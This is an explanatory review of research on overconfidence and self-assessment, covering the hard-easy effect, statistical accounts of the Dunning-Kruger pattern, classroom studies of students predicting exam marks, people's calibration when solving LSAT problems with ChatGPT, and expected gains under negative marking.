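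The Konstanz students' estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were nearly right for the quiz questions but about 9 in 50 too low for the random pairs. This fits Gigerenzer's view that people estimate their total from how they usually do on quizzes, where tricky questions are common.

### A hard-easy effect from arithmetic

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to features of the data that contribute to the hard-easy effect. One such feature is the limited confidence scale. If a class gets 40% of a set of misleading two-option questions right and the scale starts at 50%, the class will be measured as at least 10 points overconfident, even if everyone says they are guessing. A class that gets every question right can't be measured as overconfident, because the scale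 ends at 100%.

Another problem is that researchers use the share of correct answers twice, to rank sets of questions by difficulty and to calculate bias by subtracting it from average confidence. Suppose Nadia has a 70% chance on every question, knows it, and takes three quizzes of 20 questions each. She might get 12, 14 and 16 right. Luck alone would then make her seem 10 points overconfident on the first quiz, which looks hard, and 10 points underconfident on the third, which looks easy.

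Real differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If average confidence rises by *b* points for each one-point rise in the share correct, bias changes by *b* − 1 points, so it falls as questions get easier whenever *b* is below 1. For example, if the share correct drops by 10 points on a harder exam and students lower their confidence by only 6, they become 4 points more overconfident. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the general conditions for the hard-easy effect and concluded that all types of judges will show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding it in a class is therefore very weak evidence for any particular theory of how the students judge their answers.

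### Random error in the estimates

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) starts from an apparent contradiction between two kinds of research. People generally seemed underconfident when researchers took events with known probabilities and looked at the estimates people gave for them, but overconfident when researchers took people's estimates and counted how often they were right. Random error can produce both results from the same set of estimates.

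Suppose a student answers 300 questions and has a 60% chance of being right on 100 of them, a 75% chance on another 100 and a 90% chance on the rest. The student senses these chances correctly but reports them carelessly. In each group, the student reports the right figure for 60 answers and each of the other two figures for 20.

| Figure | Share correct when the student states this figure | Average statement when this is the real chance |
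|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 81% |

The student is right on only 81% of the answers they mark 90%, so they look overconfident. This is because they carelessly mark 40 answers 90% when the real chance is lower. They also carelessly give a lower figure to 40 answers whose real chance is 90%. Their estimates for all the answers with that real chance therefore average 81%, which makes them look underconfident.

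Errors like these tilt the calibration curve, but over all 300 answers the average estimate and the share correct are both 75%. Random error can therefore explain why people who say 90% are right less often than that. It can't so easily explain an average bias, such as the 10 points that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in Oregon. Random error does raise the average estimate at the bottom of a scale, because someone purely guessing between two options can't report less than 50%, and any error will make their estimate too high.

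Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence this way seem to mean something quite different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain. A student who says 90% and is right 81% of the time has given a misleading estimate whatever the reason, so a tutor might side with Harvey. But the reason affects what the tutor should do. Telling this student to be less confident would make their estimates too low on average, while helping them report more consistently would remove the problem.

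### Sensible guessing

Moore and Healy think that people could show a hard-easy effect even if they judged their results sensibly. After a test, a person has an impression of how it went but knows that such impressions can be wrong. They should therefore settle on a figure somewhere between that impression and the score they expected beforehand:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

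Suppose somebody expects to get 60% on any quiz and gives equal weight to that expectation and to their impression of how they did, so that w is 0.5. Suppose also that their impression is accurate. If they get 90% on an easy quiz, they will estimate 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75%, which is 15 points too low. If they get 30% on a hard quiz, they will estimate 45%, which is 15 points too high.

These estimates can still be the best available, because the person doesn't know that this impression is accurate. If half is the right weight, their real scores on all the quizzes that feel like 90% will average 75%.

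The best weight to put on the expectation, w, depends on how reliable the impressions are. If the scores a person might get and the errors in their impressions both follow bell curves, with variances V and E, the best w is E/(V + E). A perfect impression has no error, so w is zero and the impression replaces the expectation completely. Moore and Healy print a formula with a larger numerator, but it can't be right for a person's own score, because it would leave some weight on the expectation even when the impression is perfect.

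In their experiment, 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, and a proper scoring rule determined their payment for these forecasts. They did the same for the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The last column of the table shows how far they overrated their own score relative to that person's.

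| Quiz | Real score | Estimate after the quiz | Bias | Overrating relative to another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

People overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes but thought that others had scored even higher. Moore and Healy attribute this to people knowing less about others' results than about their own. Their estimates for others therefore stay closer to what they expected before the quiz, a score of about 5.4 for everyone.

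People's errors in estimating their own scores were much smaller than in the worked example. When Moore and Healy fitted a regression to the estimates, the real score had a weight of 0.86 and the earlier expectation only 0.08, so equal weights would badly exaggerate the effect. The scale also contributed, because the average score on the hard quizzes was below 1, which left people little room to guess too low. The errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds, even though participants learned their scores each time. That fits the theory, which holds that people who already judge sensibly have little to gain from feedback.

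### The bias that remains

People's estimates were also too precise, and Moore and Healy's theory does not explain this. For each forecast, the researchers found the range of scores to which the person had given a probability of about 90%. The real score should have fallen within these ranges about 90% of the time, but it did so only 55.1% of the time for forecasts made before the quiz. Taking the quiz removed most of the excess certainty, raising the figure to 85.6%.

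Confidence ratings for single answers can't separate excessive certainty from overestimating one's performance. A student who is 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time is both too certain and too optimistic about their score. By Moore and Healy's count, about three-quarters of studies of overestimation used such ratings.

People may still be too certain of some answers when the questions are chosen at random. The Konstanz students had no average bias on the city pairs, yet 9% of the answers they called certain were wrong. Random error could account for this as well, because an estimate of 100% can only be wrong by being too high.

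The overconfidence of 10 to 15 points commonly found in laboratory studies is therefore not a fixed feature of human judgment. In the Konstanz experiments, the average bias was between −1 and 4 points when questions were drawn at random from a familiar subject. The same comparison would be harder to run for an exam, because there is no list of all the questions an examiner could have asked.

### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

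Similar arguments apply to differences between people. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave university students tests of humour, grammar and logical reasoning, and asked them how they had done compared with the others. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter did better than about 12% of the group but thought they had done better than about 62%.

Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skills both to do the task and to judge how well they had done it. For example, a student who doesn't know that "between you and I" is wrong will make the mistake and then see nothing wrong with the sentence. Two other explanations don't assume that the students lacked the skill to judge their own work.

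In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller attributed the large overestimates of low scorers to regression to the mean and a general belief in being better than average. People's estimates are only loosely related to their results, so those with extreme results tend to give less extreme estimates. If nearly everyone also thinks they are above average, the lowest scorers' estimates will be the least accurate.

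In 2006, Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman proposed a "noise plus bias" account, in which people at every skill level are equally poor at judging their rank and the difficulty of the task determines who looks accurate. Most people think they are above average on an easy task and below average on a hard one, so high scorers happen to be right on easy tasks and low scorers on hard ones.

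A single rule can illustrate both accounts. Suppose that people's estimates of their percentile differ by only 2 points for every 10 points of difference in their true percentiles, and that the average estimate depends on how the task feels. The true percentile averages about 12.5 in the lowest-scoring quarter and about 87.5 in the highest.

| How the task feels | Average estimate, everyone | Lowest quarter's estimate | Highest quarter's estimate |
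|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Average | 50 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Hard | 35 | 27.5 | 42.5 |

On the easy task, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimate their rank by 45 points and the highest-scoring quarter underestimate theirs by 15. On the hard task, the lowest quarter overestimate by 15 points and the highest underestimate by 45. Everyone estimates their rank by the same rule in every row, so the first row reproduces the Dunning-Kruger pattern without any difference in self-knowledge.

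Luck on the test adds to the pattern. If everyone in a class has a 60% chance on each of 20 questions and correctly predicts 60%, the quarter with the worst luck will score about 46% and look overconfident by 14 points. On Krueger and Mueller's account, correcting for the test's unreliability should make the pattern disappear. According to *Unskilled and unaware?*, the evidence on that is conflicting. *Metacognitive awareness as measured by second-order judgements* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which regression to the mean explained much of the pattern but not all of the low scorers' overconfidence.

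A widespread belief in being above average can be reasonable. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) discusses Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra's argument that many such beliefs are only "apparent" overconfidence. Suppose that 80 of 100 students pass a practice test, including all 50 who belong in the top half. A student who knows only that they passed should put their chance of being in the top half at 50/80, or 62.5%. All 80 can therefore reasonably think they are probably in the top half. In Protte's experiment, people chose whether a test result or a lottery would decide who got a bonus, with even odds of winning on average. Nearly three-quarters preferred the test. Some said they wanted to be in control, so not all of these choices can count as evidence of overconfidence.

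Estimating your rank among others also differs from estimating your own score. Nederhand and colleagues report that in a study by Marissa Hartwig and John Dunlosky, the Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared when students estimated their rank but not when they estimated their own score. The low scorers may have known roughly how they had done but misjudged how everyone else had done. However, *Unskilled and unaware?* points out that in Burson's own data, high scorers estimated their own scores better than low scorers did at every level of difficulty. "Noise plus bias" therefore explains estimates of rank better than estimates of one's own score.

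Nuhfer says in *Why self-assessment matters and how we determined its validity* that the Dunning-Kruger effect has rested on "specious mathematical arguments" from the start. Nuhfer and colleagues compared self-ratings with results on a science literacy test for about 9,000 students, and concluded that most people, whatever their level, do not have greatly inflated views of their competence. That counts against the popular idea that ignorant people generally think they are brilliant, but it doesn't rule out a smaller difference in how well low and high scorers judge their answers. Statistics can produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern, though they may not produce all of it.

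### How often people misjudge an answer

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2018), in *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, built a model that allows a more direct test. It starts from the same formula for success as the model of Kumar and colleagues, in which a person with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d*. It then adds ε, the chance that the person is mistaken about whether their answer was right. The chance that they believe they answered correctly is

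B = (1 − ε) · 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)) + ε · 1/(1 + e^(a − d))

Suppose people misjudge whether their answer was right 20% of the time (ε = 0.2). Someone with a 90% chance of success will believe they were right 74% of the time: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% from right answers they recognize as right, plus 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% from wrong answers they take to be right. Someone with a 30% chance will believe they were right 38% of the time. Their real chances differ by 60 percentage points, but their impressions differ by only 36. If ε is 0.5, both will believe they were right half the time, and their impressions will contain no information about how well they did.

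The people in the model then use Bayes' rule to combine these impressions with their earlier beliefs about their ability and the questions' difficulty. A higher opinion of their own ability raises the estimates at every score, while a larger ε brings the estimates of low and high scorers closer together. Even if ε is zero, low scorers overestimate their results somewhat and high scorers underestimate theirs, because ten questions don't give a rational person enough evidence to abandon an earlier belief.

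In the first experiment, people recruited online answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many they had got right. Half learned after each answer whether it was correct. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.89 with this feedback and 0.44 without it. The model fitted best with ε at zero for the group with feedback and 0.4 for the other group, as if people without feedback misjudged whether they were right on four answers in ten. But both groups underestimated their scores on average, so the experiment did not reproduce the usual overestimation by low scorers.

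Kruger and Dunning's explanation says that ε should be higher for people who score worse. Jansen and colleagues tested this on 226 people without feedback by letting ε change with the share correct:

ε = ε₀ − α × share correct

The best fit was ε₀ = 0.45 and α = 0.1, which implies a 45% chance of misjudging an answer for someone who gets nothing right and 35% for someone who gets everything right. This version did better than a constant ε on one statistical test, but the two were almost equal on a measure that penalizes extra parameters. Jansen and colleagues call the evidence weak because so few people scored at either extreme. Their much larger test, published in 2021, supported the idea that low scorers are less sensitive to evidence about their own performance.

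The amount of evidence also depends on the subject. In an earlier study of algebra, the same team found that people estimated their results very accurately after solving equations. Students can often check their answer to an equation by substituting it back in, which they can't do with a grammar question.

### Low scorers before and after an exam

If low scorers are worse at recognizing their mistakes, taking an exam should improve their estimates less than it improves other students' estimates. *Unskilled and unaware?* tested this by comparing the physics students' predictions before each exam with their estimates afterward. It grouped students by their average score across all the exams, which reduces the effect of luck on any single exam.

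Between half and three-quarters of students adjusted their estimates correctly, which the study defines as moving closer to the real mark or ending up within 5 points of it. Low scorers generally did this as often as high scorers and changed their estimates by more, so they did notice that the exam had gone worse than they had expected. But their average error fell by less than 20%, and only a quarter to a third of them consistently halved their error or came within 5 points of their mark. High scorers did so more often, though in one of the three courses this was true only on the first exam.

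The study concludes that the Dunning-Kruger pattern has a psychological cause, but its measure favours students whose initial predictions were good. A student who starts 4 points off can leave the estimate alone and pass the study's test, while one who starts 24 points off has to move at least 12 points in the right direction. Under Moore and Healy's formula, low scorers would also correct too little if they started with high expectations and their impressions were as good as everyone else's. The result shows that most low scorers still didn't know how badly they had done after sitting the exam, but it can't show whether they were worse than others at interpreting the evidence they got from it.

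Karaca, Geraci and colleagues followed two groups of psychology students through four exams, 110 taught online and 66 in person (*Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, 2023). Before each exam, students predicted a letter grade, which the researchers converted to a percentage. The table shows average predictions and marks for the in-person students, grouped by their average mark over the four exams.

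| Group | Predicted, exam 1 | Mark, exam 1 | Predicted, exam 4 | Mark, exam 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 86.5 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 66.0 |
| Second | 87.8 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Third | 86.7 | 76.1 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Highest quarter | 88.0 | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.3 |

Before the first exam, all four quarters of the class predicted almost the same score. The lowest quarter were the most overconfident because they did worst. Luck can't explain most of their 21-point error. In a class of equally able students, luck alone would put the lowest quarter only about 5 points below average over four 30-question exams. The main problem was that students began with a high expectation that had little to do with their ability.

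By the fourth exam, the predictions followed the marks much better, and the lowest quarter's error had fallen from 21 points to 13. In the online class it fell from 15 to 11. Karaca and colleagues still describe the low scorers' accuracy as largely stable, because they found no significant difference between how much low and high scorers improved. The lowest in-person group had only 16 students, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

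### Do low scorers doubt their own estimates?

A student can predict a grade of 85% and suspect that the prediction is wrong. In 2011, Tyler Miller and Lisa Geraci asked university students to predict their exam grade and then rate their confidence in the prediction. Low scorers made less accurate predictions but were also less confident in them. In 2016, Marion Händel and Eva Fritzsche found the same when students judged single answers and whole tests. Both pairs concluded that low scorers are partly aware of how poor their estimates are.

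Low confidence ratings might have another cause. Fritzsche and other colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data and found that low scorers tended to give low confidence ratings whether or not the estimate was wrong. People also tend to be less sure of estimates in the middle of a scale than of those near the ends, and low scorers make more estimates in the middle. Händel and Markus Dresel reported in 2018 that low scorers were more confident in their inaccurate estimates than in their accurate ones, while high scorers showed the opposite pattern. If so, low scorers' doubts would not help identify which estimates to distrust.

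Karaca and colleagues looked at whether such doubts grow with experience. Their students rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. In the online class, the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 2.96 before the first exam and 3.04 before the fourth, so they had not become less sure after three disappointing results. The lowest quarter was not significantly less confident than the highest in either class. It was less confident than the third quarter in the online class, but the in-person class had no significant differences between quarters.

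Steady confidence is also hard to interpret when the predictions are changing. The lowest quarter of the in-person class lowered their predictions by 7 points over the term, and had some reason to trust the new ones more. More worryingly, Karaca and colleagues found that students who had been confident in one prediction tended to predict a higher grade next time. After accounting for confidence, how far students had overestimated their last result was not significantly related to their next prediction.

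Nederhand and colleagues tested more directly whether students doubt the estimates that turn out to be wrong. They had 251 university psychology students and 302 secondary school students in the Netherlands estimate their grades after an exam and rate their confidence in the estimates. Confidence did not differ between low and high scorers in either group. University students with larger errors were slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.197), but confidence accounted for only about 4% of the variation in error. Among the secondary school students, confidence was unrelated to error in French, German or mathematics.

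The university students in that study did not show the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern either. The top quarter misjudged their grade by 1.70 points on a ten-point scale and the bottom quarter by 0.79, and most students expected a lower grade than they got. The weakest students in a class are therefore not always the worst at judging how they have done.

Even a well-founded doubt may not help students who don't know whether their prediction is too high or too low. A student who predicts 84%, give or take 15 points, has no more reason to study than one who is certain of 84%, unless they care more about avoiding a bad result than about getting a good one. The low scorers in the physics courses often knew that their predictions had been too high, but only after the exam, when they could no longer study for it.

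## What makes people's estimates better or worse?

A student who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right but gets 65% right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. That bias can disappear in several ways, some of which don't involve better self-knowledge.

| What the student changes | Average confidence | Share correct | Bias (points) | ROC area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
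| Nothing | 80% | 65% | +15 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rates every answer at 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Learns more, keeps the same ratings | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Lowers only the wrong answers, to 37% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |

A student who cuts every rating to 65% has learned their usual mark, and one who studies harder has learned more of the subject, but only the student in the last row knows which answers to check. In most classroom studies, students predict only their total score, so these studies can't detect whether students have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They can show that bias has fallen, but that may be because marks went up.

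### A semester of exams

*Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* is one of the more encouraging studies of repeated exams. It followed a class of 310 students (290 by the count in its methods section) through four exams. Just before each one, students wrote down the percentage they expected to get. On the first exam, they expected 85% on average and got 71%. On the final, their average prediction was 2.2 points too low.

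| | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated by 10 points or more | 59.7% | 35.5% | 26.5% | 8.1% |
| Underestimated by 10 points or more | 0% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 19.4% |

The lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their marks by 32 points on the first exam and by 6 on the final. Both their predictions and their marks had changed. Predictions also separated strong students from weak ones better on the third exam than on the first, though students could have done this just by remembering their earlier marks. Some students overcorrected, since more than twice as many greatly underestimated their marks on the final as greatly overestimated them. About 5% of the class were off by at least 10 points on every exam, and they were among the lowest performers.

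Other classes have improved much less. In *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident*, Foster, Was and colleagues (2017) studied an educational psychology course in which students had far more practice. Their overconfidence did not decline over the 13 exams, and according to Morphew it grew. Students' predictions were unrelated to their previous scores. Those scores predicted the next result with little bias, so students could have removed most of the error by using their last mark as their prediction.

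Students may not adjust their predictions after earlier exams because they are thinking about the mark they want. Serra and DeMarree's *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* found that predictions were biased toward the desired mark more than a week before an exam, immediately after one, and across all four exams of a semester. A student who gets 70% may still want 90% on the next exam, and so predict too high a mark again.

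In an introductory statistics class, by contrast, students' estimates improved greatly. Lebedinsky compared more than 2,000 quiz scores with the scores students thought they had got in *Do Students Know How Much They Know?* and suggests that frequent testing may explain the improvement. Frequent testing can't be enough by itself, because Foster's students sat 13 exams without a similar improvement. A more important difference may be that the statistics students made their estimates after each quiz. They could learn what a good or bad quiz felt like, whereas a student predicting an exam has to guess what will be on it.

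The biology course also had practice exams, group quizzes and in-class questions that let students compare their answers with everyone else's. Any of these might have helped students make better estimates, and so might the format of the final exam, where half the questions covered material from earlier in the course. The study has no comparison group that sat the same exams without the extra activities.

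The difficulty of the exams can also make students seem to improve. Morphew's physics students sat four exams with quite different average marks. The second row of the table gives the average overestimate, calculated from the published group averages, for students who received no feedback on their predictions.

| | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, whole class | 72.2% | 61.3% | 78.5% | 65.1% |
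| Average overestimate (points) | 12 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

Students' overconfidence had shrunk by the third exam, but this doesn't show they had learned to predict their marks, because that exam was the easiest and most of the overconfidence came back on the harder final. Morphew also grouped students by how their bias changed over the semester. About 21% were fairly accurate throughout. Another 11%, from all levels of the class, overestimated their marks by about 20 points at first and had reduced that by more than 10 points by the final. The bias of the other two-thirds rose and fell from one exam to the next.

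### Telling students how far off they were

Students normally get their marks back but not their predictions, which they may have forgotten or may remember as lower than they were. Tyler Miller and Lisa Geraci gave psychology students both after every exam. Morphew reports that low performers' predictions became more accurate over the semester although their marks did not improve, so higher marks can't explain the gain in accuracy. A later study by Callender, Franco-Watkins and Roberts had similar results but no randomised control group, and better marks may explain much of the gain.

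Morphew tried the same kind of feedback in a randomised trial with 284 physics students. After each exam, half received an email with their predicted score, their real score and whether they had guessed too high or too low. The others got only their marks. The table shows students' average overestimate, in points, grouped by their marks over all four exams.

| Group | Exam 1, no feedback | Exam 1, feedback group | Final, no feedback | Final, feedback group |
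|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 21.7 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 25.8 |
| Second | 12.8 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| Third | 9.8 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Highest quarter | 3.1 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Nobody had received an email before the first exam. By the final, students in the lower half of the class who had been getting the emails were about half a standard deviation more overconfident (d = 0.51) than those who had not. The emails made no detectable difference in the upper half.

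This is weak evidence that feedback does harm. The groups did not differ significantly on the second or third exam, and the test of whether feedback affected weak and strong students differently on the final fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The result may also reflect how easy the third exam was. Many students underestimated their marks on it and learned this from the last email before the final. They may then have predicted higher marks for the final, which was harder. The trial does not support the idea that showing weak students how wrong they were is enough to improve their estimates.

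Feedback of this kind is unlikely to improve resolution much. A student who learns that they guessed 12 points too high for the whole exam still doesn't know which answers they were too confident about. Morphew had no data on individual answers because the course instructors didn't want students to rate each one during an exam that counted.

### Teaching and training

The following semester, the biology instructor tried to improve students' predictions before the first exam. A new class of 290 took a 25-question test on the first day and then guessed how they had done. Although 57% thought they had scored above 70%, only 11% had. The instructor used this to start a discussion of overconfidence and showed them how far the previous class had overestimated its scores on the first exam. In a second discussion, students heard that rereading notes makes people feel they know more than they do,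 and that recalling the material from memory works better. The instructor urged them to finish each practice exam before looking at the answers. Each discussion took less than 20 minutes.

These students overestimated their first exam by 3.5 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the same instructor's previous class. About 7 points of that 10-point improvement came from higher marks, which averaged 78%, up from 71%, and only about 3 came from lower predictions. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation* also attributes the improvement mainly to performance. The lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated by 18 points.

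That is a good result for the students if the discussions caused it, but the study did not assign students to classes at random, and a second comparison class had a different instructor. In that class, 13.6% of students withdrew, compared with 4.9% of those who had the discussions, and the analysis excluded students who withdrew. If mostly weak students withdrew, that would have raised the comparison class's average mark, so the real benefit may be larger than the measured one.

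Händel, Harder and Dresel (2020), in *Enhanced monitoring accuracy and test performance*, studied 209 undergraduates to test whether training students to judge their performance adds anything to repeated testing. They report that the training improved both the accuracy of students' judgments and their test performance. Repeated testing was a sensible comparison, because taking tests helps people learn and shows them what they don't know. But as in the biology class, students who know more can appear to judge themselves better, so the two improvements are hard to separate.

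Janssen and Lazonder combined 35 studies in their *Meta-Analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (2024). The benefit was largest for interventions that targeted metacognitive knowledge, meaning what students know about learning strategies, the demands of tasks and their own strengths and weaknesses. This fits with the rather poor results of telling students only how far off their predictions were, which leaves them to guess what went wrong. Students who know, for example, that rereading creates a false sense of mastery can do something about it.

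Many training programmes combine several elements, which makes it difficult to tell which ones work. Händel, Nett and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the reciprocal effects and micro-development of metacognitive monitoring strategies*, point out that most studies of strategy training also gave students feedback, which might make judgments more accurate on its own. They therefore followed 273 students over five days of exam preparation, with a knowledge test and a survey each day. Students who checked their learning more effectively, for example by testing themselves, became more likely to notice whether they understood something. But the quality of these strategies and the accuracy with which students judged their test answers had no significant effect on each other.

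The diary study measured accuracy by how well students recognized their right answers as right and their wrong answers as wrong, so its results apply to single questions, unlike the predictions of exam marks. Five days may be too short for better study habits to improve such judgments. The medical students in London who used certainty-based marking practised for longer and learned at once whether each answer was right, but there was no comparison group. So it is still doubtful whether classroom training improves resolution, even where it reduces average overconfidence.

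### Paying for accuracy

Morphew's students could win $30 for an accurate prediction, but those in the lowest quarter who received no feedback still overestimated their marks on the final by about 18 points. Because all the students were eligible for the prizes, the study doesn't show whether these students would have overestimated by more without them.

A bonus did not eliminate overconfidence in an online experiment either. In Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 207 people answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and were promised extra money for a close estimate of their score. On average, they got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6. They overestimated slightly more than an earlier group of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without a bonus.

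This result suggests that most people were not simply being careless. Somebody who can't tell which of their answers are wrong can't estimate their score much better just because there is a reward. But the bonus was only 50 pence, and the two groups took part years apart, so the result does not prove that money makes no difference.

### Answering with a chatbot's help

The group of 207 served as a comparison for people who solved the same problems with ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, they gave all 246 participants access to ChatGPT and compared their performance with that of Jansen and colleagues' earlier sample of 3,543 people, who worked without it. In the second, they assigned one group to work with ChatGPT and one to work without it, and offered both the bonus.

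Each problem appeared beside a chat window. Participants with AI had to send at least one message per problem, chose their own final answer, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. At the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had got right.

| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Problems right (of 20) | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
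| Estimated number right | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence when right | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| ROC area | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Jansen's participants averaged 9.45. People in the first study, who used AI, scored about 3.5 points higher and overestimated their own scores by about the same amount. Fernandes and colleagues round the difference in scores to three points and the overestimate to four.

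In the second study, however, people without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points and people with AI by 3.8, so AI raised scores and estimates by almost equal amounts. Aalto University publicised the research under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which is misleading because people were badly overconfident with or without AI. Both groups were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and AI made no visible difference to this.

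Much of the error in people's estimates when they used AI may have come from overestimating the chatbot. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Participants believed on average that ChatGPT alone would get about 17 or 18 of the 20 problems right, but the version used, GPT-4o from May 2024, averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Someone who copies every answer and thinks the chatbot gets 17 right will naturally estimate 17 for themselves. If the chatbot got all 20 right, the same person would underestimate their score without having become any worse at judging their own reasoning.

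Fernandes and colleagues also concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared with AI. They based this on a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from "noise", the extent to which people lack information about their own skill. Noise was clearly present without AI but not with it. However, the lowest scorers still overestimated more than the highest scorers. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. In the second study, the lowest quarter overestimated more in both groups. Part of that difference comes from the scale, since a person who gets 16 right can't overestimate by more than 4.

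The evidence that AI literacy makes estimates worse is also weak. Participants who used AI filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and practical use of it. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Self-rated technical understanding therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. The correlation for critical appraisal was smaller and significant only in the second study, and the correlation for practical use was not significant in either. Since participants rated their own literacy, people who generally rate themselves highly would produce the same correlation even if knowledge of AI had no effect.

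In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21 with the ROC area), but the first study found no significant relationship. To find out whether AI literacy harms self-assessment, researchers would need to test what people actually know about AI.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews this and other research and proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of people's work, their understanding, their estimate of their ability and the accuracy of that estimate. For example, a student who uses AI can hand in an excellent essay and feel like an excellent writer but have learned little. Koch therefore rejects the popular idea that AI simply amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch also says that AI widens the gap between people's scores and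 their estimates, but the second study does not support this. Koch warns that the direct evidence covers only a few kinds of task.

Students who practise with a chatbot may misjudge how well they will do in an exam without it. In a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, described by Koch, school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than a control group, but 17% worse on a later test without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), those students did not recognize the decline. They had seen themselves finish many problems, which is normally a good sign that a student can do them.

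Maier and colleagues tried to prevent this in an experiment with 704 people who practised fractions and then took a test without help. Most of them practised with a chatbot that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Some of the chatbot users saw messages between problems about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. Others earned more points for correct answers if they used less help. The extra points made no detectable difference. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of getting a test question right by a factor of 1.51, which would turn a 50% chance into about 60%.

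Neither result shows that the messages made people better at judging their own answers, because someone who has practised more can get more questions right and still not know which ones they got wrong.

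## Do people use their estimates well when a wrong answer costs marks?

Many exams deduct marks for wrong answers but not for blanks. Under this negative marking, students can lose marks by misjudging their chance of being right, or by judging it correctly and then being too cautious or too bold about answering.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses c marks and a blank scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, a student who answers can expect to gain

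p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

The expected gain is positive when p is greater than t = c/(1 + c), so t is the threshold for answering. In terms of t, the expected gain equals (1 + c)(p − t).

| Marks lost per error (c) | Answer if the chance is above | Blind guess, two options | Blind guess, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | +0.38 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.33 | −0.07 |
| 1/2 | 33% | +0.25 | −0.20 |
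| 1 | 50% | 0 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 91% | −4.50 | −7.80 |

Examiners often set the penalty at 1/(n − 1) for questions with n options, so that a blind guess gains nothing on average. The threshold above which answering gains marks on average is then a 1/n chance of being right. Certainty-based marking works on the same principle but has two thresholds.

Misjudging the chance of being right loses a student marks only if the estimate and the real chance are on opposite sides of the threshold for answering. The expected loss is then (1 + c) times the distance between the real chance and the threshold, however far off the estimate was.

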